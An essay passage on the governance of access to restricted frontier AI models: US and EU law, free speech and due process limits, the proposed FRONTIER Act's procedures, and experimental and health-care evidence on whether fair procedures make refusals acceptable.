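California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish the intended uses of each new frontier model and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This meets part of the publicity condition, since developers have to disclose that general restrictions exist. But the law does not require them to admit anyone, explain a refusal or hear an appeal. Goyal and colleagues add that the Hugging Face break-in did not have to be reported under the law, because it defines incidents narrowly.

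New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also concentrates on safety plans and incident reports and gives refused applicants no rights. Since August 2026, officials enforcing the EU's AI Act have been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They can also make a provider restrict or withdraw a model. Providers must give technical information to businesses that build a model into their own products, but the Act does not oblige them to accept any business as a customer. All three laws therefore let the allocator choose its users.

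European data protection law comes closer to a right of appeal. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a person subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects can usually contest it and demand human review. If OpenAI's automated system refused access to a researcher in Berlin, the researcher could argue that losing a professional tool is significant enough. A court might disagree, and a refused company could not use the right because it protects only individuals.

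### Free speech and due process

A government that restricts AI models has to respect constitutional limits that do not apply to Anthropic. American courts are suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission to speak. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a government licence to publish an encryption program. A district court held that the program's source code was speech, but Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that the case left no binding precedent. They think the First Amendment probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights.

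Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a government may limit the transfer of model weights because of what they do, since weights generally express nothing. It adds that courts have upheld such limits even on source code. By contrast, another Lawfare article argues that language models are themselves models of expression and have a clear claim to the strongest First Amendment protection.

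Much of this debate concerns the publication of weights. Under restricted access the developer keeps the weights, and the dispute is over whether officials may tell the developer whom to serve. A court could fairly easily treat a model that scans code for flaws as a tool. Fable 5 would be a harder case, because it is a general model that people also use to write and argue, and because the June order took it away from everyone.

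Mark and Scher expect courts to permit licensing if it comes with clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review and a burden of proof on the government. The Supreme Court required similar safeguards of film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme, whether or not weights are speech. Even someone who doubts the free-speech argument has reason to include these protections, because a developer that can make officials prove their case to a judge already has much of what the appeals condition requires.

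The guarantee of due process applies when the government takes away somebody's liberty or property. A hope of getting access is neither, so it does not by itself entitle an applicant to a fair procedure. If a statute required officials to approve everyone who met stated criteria, it would create an entitlement, and officials would then owe applicants a fair procedure. Mark and Scher therefore advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and from what point. But because clear criteria can give applicants a right to a hearing, officials who want to avoid hearings have a reason to keep their criteria vague.

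If US officials in effect decide applications for Anthropic's Specialized Access, a refused firm could argue that the government owes it due process. But the firm would have to prove what the officials did, and Anthropic's rules do not define their role.

The June export order shows that little of this may help in practice. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the usual judicial review of agency decisions, so challengers are left mainly with constitutional claims. The Cato Institute objects that the government justified the order with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation, and that Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get it lifted.

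A voluntary framework also avoids the courts, because a company that agrees to a restriction has no reason to sue. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that large developers confident of their influence may gain more from shaping how officials use their discretion than from comprehensive regulation. These developers may therefore have the least interest in suing, even though they have the most money for lawyers.

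In a separate dispute, Anthropic has sued over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

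### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could give the government a clearer power to restrict models, with limits on its use. H.R. 9925, a House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

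According to the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an order could apply to "particular persons or categories of persons", so the Secretary could use it to decide who gets access. The bill would set these deadlines, counted from the day the developer receives a provisional order:

| Step | Latest day |
|---|---|
| Congress receives a copy | About 3 |
| The developer applies for a hearing | 10 |
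| The Secretary decides after the hearing | 40 |
| The provisional order lapses or a final order replaces it | 45 |
| The final order lapses unless renewed | 135 |

The Secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. At the hearing, the developer would see all the information the Secretary had relied on, and the Secretary would have to show that the evidence was adequate. The Secretary would have to publish written reasons for a final order and explain any redactions. Each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts, so a restriction could not continue automatically after rivals had released equally dangerous models.

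The bill would let courts hear only constitutional claims until there was a final order. If the Secretary issued a provisional order that lasted 19 days, as the June export order did, and never made it final, no judge would ever decide whether the evidence had justified it. Congress would still learn of the order within days, and the developer could demand a hearing.

Supporters of this delay can argue that courts are too slow for a threat measured in days. The no-fly litigation took years, and Mark and Scher fear that even ordinary agency procedure may be too slow for AI. But officials can impose a restriction first and defend it afterwards, so review need not delay protection. Judges can also move quickly. Two English courts ruled on Child B's treatment in a single day, and the lung lawsuit changed a national rule within a week. The parties in both cases could discuss the evidence openly,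 however, and a judge assessing classified tests of a model will probably need longer.

The bill could let a court hear an urgent challenge to a provisional order while leaving the order in force. As it stands, a developer could wait 45 days for its first chance at full review, which is about half the time between OpenAI's last two specialised cyber models. Even then, the judge would ask only whether the Secretary had acted lawfully and reasonably, not whether the decision was right.

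Reformers outside Congress want many of the same protections. War on the Rocks calls for written determinations, strict time limits, proportionality and judicial review, and proposes that the body that evaluates models should not have the power to restrict them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* says developers should be able to appeal to another government authority. The bill does not provide this at the hearing stage, because the Secretary who issued the order would either make the decision or choose the officer who conducts the hearing.

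The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review of any order to restrict a model, whatever legal authority officials use. The bill covers only restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to follow its procedure to impose one, and a developer could sue if they didn't. But officials might still restrict a model through export controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping a valuable technology from competitors, and the bill's protections would then not apply.

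The bill would also do little for applicants. The hearing is for the developer, so a hospital that lost access would depend on the developer to contest the order. The hospital might try to challenge a final order under general administrative law, but the bill does not mention such a right. It does not require a company to justify its own refusals either.

The bill would require the largest developers to hire independent verification organisations, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether their models' expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risks. Because the assessment compares totals, a company could pass after serving 200 large firms and refusing every small hospital. The bill would also protect these auditors from nearly all lawsuits over disasters involving models they have assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct,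 so a bank that suffered large losses after a careless approval could not sue the auditor.

The bill would leave states less room to fill these gaps. It would stop them from imposing new duties on developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, which might include a duty to publish access criteria. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws this clause targets.

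LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the bill, a referral to two House committees on 23 July, and no further action by September. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

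If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November. WilmerHale expects them to use hearings and subpoenas to examine how agencies have handled AI, and it expects closer scrutiny of how companies test their models, decide on their uses and monitor them after release.

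## Whether fair procedures make refusals acceptable: the evidence from health care

A court can't make refused applicants accept a decision, even if it can make the allocator follow its own rules. Daniels and Sabin's theory is mainly about when an allocator has the right to decide, and no survey can prove that it does. Nine in ten refused applicants might accept the result because the allocator persuaded them with false reasons, or they might object to it and be wrong.

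The theory also makes a testable prediction. According to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, a plan for a study of local health bodies in England, Daniels and Sabin expect open and consistent decisions to seem more acceptable and legitimate to the people they affect. Political scientists define perceived legitimacy as the belief that decision-makers have the right to decide and that others should accept their decisions. This belief is useful to an allocator because honest applicants who accept a refusal are probably less likely to borrow a colleague's approved account or move their work to an unmonitored open model.

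### Openness about painful choices

Jenny de Fine Licht, a political scientist at the University of Gothenburg, has tested the effects of openness using invented cases. Participants read about a decision whose details vary at random, then say what they think of it.

De Fine Licht and Naurin (2010), in *Open Procedures and public legitimacy*, describe one such experiment on health care. Ordinary citizens read that health authorities would stop paying for in vitro fertilisation and spend the money on psychiatric care for adolescents. Most read a newspaper article that also described the procedure. In some versions doctors decided and in others politicians did, with or without advice from a panel of citizens, and the article was either favourable or unfavourable. A control group learned only the decision.

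The control group ended up trusting health care institutions the most, significantly more even than people who read a favourable article about a decision in which the public had taken part. The draft paper shows that openness can reduce trust, but not by how much, because it gives neither the size of the difference nor the number of participants.

De Fine Licht and Naurin explain the result by what psychologists call a taboo trade-off, a comparison between things that people feel nobody should compare, such as money and human life. People may know that health services have to make such comparisons and still dislike seeing one. Another possible explanation is that the control group had no reason to think anybody was hiding the procedure, since the article didn't mention it. A security researcher who asks why OpenAI refused an application and gets no answer has reason to suspect that OpenAI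 is hiding its procedure.

The same paper reports an experiment in which openness helped. Upper secondary students read about a school conference that set rules on mobile phones and on complaints against teachers. They thought the procedure least fair when the representatives met behind closed doors and announced the rules without giving reasons. They thought it significantly fairer when the representatives explained the rules after meeting in private. Being able to watch the conference by webcam as well did not make it seem any fairer, unless the students also read an extract in which the representatives listened to each other's arguments. With an extract that showed them bargaining and making threats, the procedure seemed no fairer than with the explanation alone.

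De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) concluded that decision-makers can significantly improve their legitimacy in the public's eyes by carefully explaining afterwards what they decided in private. This approach suits an AI company, which can explain a refusal without disclosing the reviewers' discussion.

De Fine Licht (2014), in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, then compared an ordinary decision with one that affected people's safety. According to a summary by Business of Government (2014), some of the 1,032 participants read that a town had closed a library to fund a non-profit group, and others read that it had built pedestrian crossings instead of traffic barriers. When the process was fully open, people accepted the library's closure even if they disagreed with it. In the traffic case, people were more willing to protest when the process was fully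 open than when the decision was explained afterwards. De Fine Licht still found some openness better than none, which conflicts with the health experiment. However, the health experiment measured trust in health care institutions as a whole, while De Fine Licht measured whether people thought the decision was fair and would accept it.

In *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, de Fine Licht concluded from five experiments that openness can raise perceived legitimacy but can also lower it, most notably when lives are at stake. Giving justifications alone could work as well as more demanding kinds of openness, or better. These findings are a problem for any AI allocator that publishes how it weighs its mistakes. If it announced that it considers one wrongful approval as bad as 999 wrongful refusals, some readers would be shocked to see a ratio at all. The publicity condition would still require it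 to disclose the ratio, because people who bear a risk have a claim to know how others have weighed it. If the ratio is a bad one, their trust may also fall for good reason.

People can also trust a procedure for bad reasons. De Fine Licht's *Transparency actually* reports an experiment with 1,099 participants, in which those who thought a decision-making process was open were more willing to accept the decision. But their impressions depended largely on cues such as statements from outside sources, and the actual degree of openness had no direct effect on acceptance. An allocator could therefore gain more acceptance from a respected expert's praise than from publishing its criteria. Anyone who measures how readily applicants accept an allocator's decisions should also check what it disclosed.

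### The fair process effect and unwelcome outcomes

People are more willing to accept a decision when they believe that the procedure was fair, which psychologists call the fair process effect. An allocator controls its procedure but not what applicants believe about it. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) tested both how the procedure affects that belief and how the belief affects acceptance. Few researchers had done this. Of the 500 articles the team surveyed in 2009, only 52 had experiments that varied the procedure itself, and only three of those specifically measured whether people accepted the decision.

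The team ran 28 experimental comparisons in Sweden. In most of them, participants gave their opinion on a proposal, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools, then read what the decision was and who had made it. In nine, the researchers gave high school classes real money, about $290 each on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a class celebration, and randomly assigned each class a procedure for deciding. All participants then rated how fair the procedure was and how willing they were to accept the decision.

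Four of the comparisons illustrate the results. Acceptance is measured from 0 (complete rejection) to 1 (complete acceptance), so an effect of 0.1 is a tenth of the scale.

| What varied | Participants | Procedure's effect on perceived fairness | Procedure's effect on acceptance | Preferred outcome's effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A referendum or the local council decides whether to ban begging | 1,001 adults | 0.123 | 0.024 (not significant) | 0.416 |
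| A referendum or officials decide whether to ban religious symbols in schools | 312 adults | 0.285 | 0.097 | 0.397 |
| An expert decides how to use the money, with or without a class discussion first | 118 students | 0.166 | 0.015 (not significant) | 0.177 |
| The class votes on the money, with or without interference by the organisers | 210 students | 0.102 | 0.135 | 0.249 |

In the survey about begging, which used a random sample of Swedish adults, a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.123 compared with a council decision. Moving from the lowest to the highest perceived fairness went with a rise of 0.467 in acceptance. The referendum also had a small negative effect on acceptance that didn't pass through perceived fairness. The total effect was therefore

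0.123 × 0.467 − 0.034 ≈ 0.02.

Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by about 0.42, or two and a half points on the seven-point scale participants used. It also raised perceived fairness by 0.258, about twice as much as the referendum did. People who lost therefore rated the same procedure as less fair than people who won did. If an AI company asked refused applicants whether its process was fair, their answers would partly reflect the refusal.

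Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome's effect as about twice the procedure's, but their results suggest a wider gap. Across the 27 main comparisons, the simple average effect is 0.33 for the outcome and 0.04 for the procedure. The procedure's total effect on acceptance was statistically significant in only seven of them.

Interference did lower acceptance, by 0.135 in the last comparison in the table, where the organisers made some classes vote again to help the side that had lost. A good procedure may not raise acceptance much, but people seem to notice when somebody breaks the rules. That gives an allocator a reason to take enforcement seriously. The evidence is weaker than the number of students suggests, because the researchers assigned procedures to whole classes, and the two field studies included only 33 classes in total.

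*Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports experiments in two surveys of the general population, in which people also found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way. Another study, co-written by Esaiasson, found that politicians gained more acceptance by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion, but only if citizens believed that the politicians had paid attention, which the losing side found hard to believe.

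Procedure may matter more than these results suggest. Most participants were aged 16 to 19, although the adults responded similarly. Many of the comparisons were between procedures that Swedes probably already consider legitimate, such as a referendum and a council vote. None compared a refusal with reasons to a refusal without them. Esaiasson and colleagues also studied policies that affect everyone at once, and they suggest that procedure may matter more when an authority decides about one person, as with a building permit. Anthropic's rule against admitting individuals to its upper tiers is a policy, but its refusal of a particular firm is much more like a decision on a permit. The researchers also accept that fair procedures may build trust over many decisions, which an experiment about a single decision cannot measure.

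### What an authority does after it has decided

De Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2023), in *Det är inte över förrän det är över* ("It's not over until it's over"), summarise two experiments on what officials can do once a decision is final. In each, Swedish participants read that their municipality would close a school. In one experiment, 2,911 people took the role of local residents. In the other, 3,704 people imagined that their own children went to the school.

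Parents were harder to win over than the general public, as the researchers had expected. They still reacted better when officials told them about the closure directly instead of through the media and explained what it would achieve, such as better teaching. It also helped to let parents influence how the closure happened, for example by helping to organise school transport. These steps helped whether or not officials had consulted parents beforehand. The summary gives no effect sizes, and the researchers stress that reading a story about a closure is different from experiencing one.

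An AI company could do much the same. It could give the applicant the reason itself, explain whom the restriction protects, and let the applicant choose between a lower tier now and a longer review. But it should not pretend to listen. De Fine Licht and Naurin cite research in which people who had a say but little influence reacted worse than people who had no say. They also cite an experiment in which people with no say were more upset when explicitly reminded of it. OpenAI's August message ruling out appeals was honest, but it gave applicants that kind of reminder.

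### The four conditions in three African districts

The experiments tested openness and a say in decisions, but not all four of Daniels and Sabin's conditions together. The largest attempt to test all four together in practice was REACT (Response to Accountable Priority Setting for Trust in Health Systems). It ran for five years from 2006 in Mbarali in Tanzania, Malindi in Kenya and Kapiri Mposhi in Zambia.

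Health planners in poorer countries often ranked diseases by the harm they caused and treatments by their cost-effectiveness. REACT's founders thought that relying on such rankings alone had failed. *Accountable priority setting for trust in health systems* argues that these methods consider too few values and had not produced the lasting improvements that planners intended. REACT asked district health teams to meet the four conditions as well. Its publicity condition was stricter than most. *Promoting community participation in priority setting in district health systems* explains that teams had to communicate actively with people and give reasons that both providers and users of health care could accept.

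The aim stated in *Implementing accountability for reasonableness framework at district level in Tanzania* was to make priority setting fairer and more legitimate, then measure any change in the quality and equity of services and in people's trust in them. *The accountability for reasonableness approach to guide priority setting in health systems* (Byskov, Marchal and colleagues, 2014) combines the findings from all three districts. Health workers and community representatives generally shared the values behind the four conditions. In some places the main change was greater awareness of fairness, while in others more people took part in setting priorities.

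In Mbarali the approach made decisions more open and involved more people, but the district had little power to act on its own priorities. Money from the central government arrived late and unpredictably, few residents knew about the process, and the means of holding officials to account were weak. A district team can choose priorities by an excellent procedure and still have no money to carry them out. Independent maintainers might be in a similar position if an AI company consulted them about its criteria but had no computing power left to offer them.

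REACT's findings are mostly about how the district teams worked. They do not establish that patients got better care or were more willing to accept going without it. Maluka, Kamuzora and colleagues (2010), in *Improving district level health planning and priority setting in Tanzania*, asked whether the approach was acceptable to health managers, local officials, health workers and members of user boards and committees, all of whom had some role in the system. Patients who had gone without treatment might have answered differently.

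The design also makes it hard to credit the four conditions with the changes. The project worked in one district per country, and its researchers helped bring about the changes they studied, a method called action research. Any improvement might have come from the conditions, from changes in national policy, or from five years of attention by outsiders. The researchers had also worked on the approach for some time. *What do District Health Planners in Tanzania think about improving priority setting* (Mshana, Shemilu and colleagues 2007), a study of planners' views before the project, shares three authors with the report of the project's main findings seven years later. Independent researchers would have less reason to hope that the approach worked. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and people who understand a theory may be best placed to introduce it.

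### Hospitals that fail the test

Much of the other evidence comes from case studies that compare one institution's practice with the four conditions. For example, *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* examines a Ugandan hospital, and another case study examines a Canadian hospital that was deciding whether to adopt a new way of repairing damaged arteries.

*Setting healthcare priorities in hospitals*, a review of the research, found that hospitals failed the relevance condition in every study that used Daniels and Sabin's conditions. Hospitals had formal reasons for their decisions, but politics, personal relationships and the persuasiveness of particular staff also influenced the outcome. Managers often lacked evidence to support the formal reasons, and they left frontline staff and the public out of the process.

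Hospitals generally fell short on publicity too. They told mainly the people who had taken part, and didn't give reasons for their decisions. Only four of 12 studies found a formal way to appeal. In the other eight, dissatisfied staff went directly to the chief executive, which is much easier for a senior surgeon than for a junior nurse. OpenAI's enterprise customers have a similar advantage over individuals when they can turn to an account team. Hospitals generally had no way to enforce a fair process.

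The review found no hospital that met the relevance condition, but a hospital can have good reasons for most of its decisions and still fail because a few depended on personal connections. Since none met the condition, these cases can't show whether relevant reasons make refusals more acceptable. Researchers would need to compare hospitals that meet the condition with hospitals that don't.

Researchers have rarely looked at results. *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level*, a 2018 review of decisions by hospitals and local health bodies, found 16 evaluations, 12 of which used Daniels and Sabin's framework. Eleven covered only the procedure, two covered only its consequences, and three covered both. In some studies, the people who make the decisions also assess them. For example, *What do hospital decision-makers in Ontario, Canada, have to say* reports managers' opinions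 of the fairness of priority setting in their own hospitals. Those opinions are weak evidence of whether patients who are refused treatment consider the refusals fair.

Health policy organisations have continued to develop the theory anyway. In *Open and Inclusive* (2023), the World Bank and two Norwegian partners proposed criteria for fair decisions about health financing. The criteria keep the theory's requirements for public reasons, revision and enforcement, and add accurate information, public participation and the inclusion of people whom officials tend to overlook. The additions respond to real weaknesses, including the exclusion of frontline staff and the public, which the hospital studies found. But a controlled trial is still needed to show whether meeting the criteria makes people more willing to accept the decisions.

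### What carries over to AI access

There appears to be no comparable trial of access to AI models, and no published survey of refused applicants or of public opinion on how companies should choose among applicants. Complaints on OpenAI's user forum come from people annoyed enough to write, so they can't show how a typical applicant reacts. Lavinda's study of academic programmes examined their terms and one delayed award, but not how rejected researchers reacted.

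Applicants for AI access will probably also care more about the outcome than the procedure. A security firm refused access to GPT-6 Cyber is unlikely to be satisfied by a well-written explanation. Most of the recent appeals against NICE's guidance concerned treatments it had not recommended, which is consistent with this.

Still, reasons can help an AI applicant correct a problem and perhaps get access, for example by sending clearer ownership papers. They could not help the participants in the Swedish experiments in this way, since parents cannot stop a school closure by sending in a document. Explanations would therefore be useful to AI applicants even if they did not make refusals seem more legitimate.

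Firms may also react differently from the students and citizens in the experiments. A firm's response is partly a business decision, and its managers may accept an unfair refusal calmly if another AI company offers a similar model. An independent researcher with no alternative may be much more upset by a fair one. For both, actions after a refusal are better evidence of acceptance than stated opinions. The AI company could record how many refused applicants reapply with stronger evidence, complain to a regulator or are later caught sharing an account. It would need to exclude known impostors, because their dissatisfaction doesn't indicate a flaw in the procedure.

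An AI company could run the missing trial cheaply. It could randomly pick half of its refused applicants to get the usual message, and send the others a specific reason and the name of a reviewer who will answer questions. The draw wouldn't affect who got access, and the reasons could come from a list the company had already published. With 500 refused applicants, the company would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference in acceptance of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, if answers varied about as much as in the Swedish survey on begging. Detecting a difference of 0.04, the average effect of procedure in the Swedish experiments, would take about 1,500 applicants. OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September, so it may well have refused enough applicants to run the larger trial.
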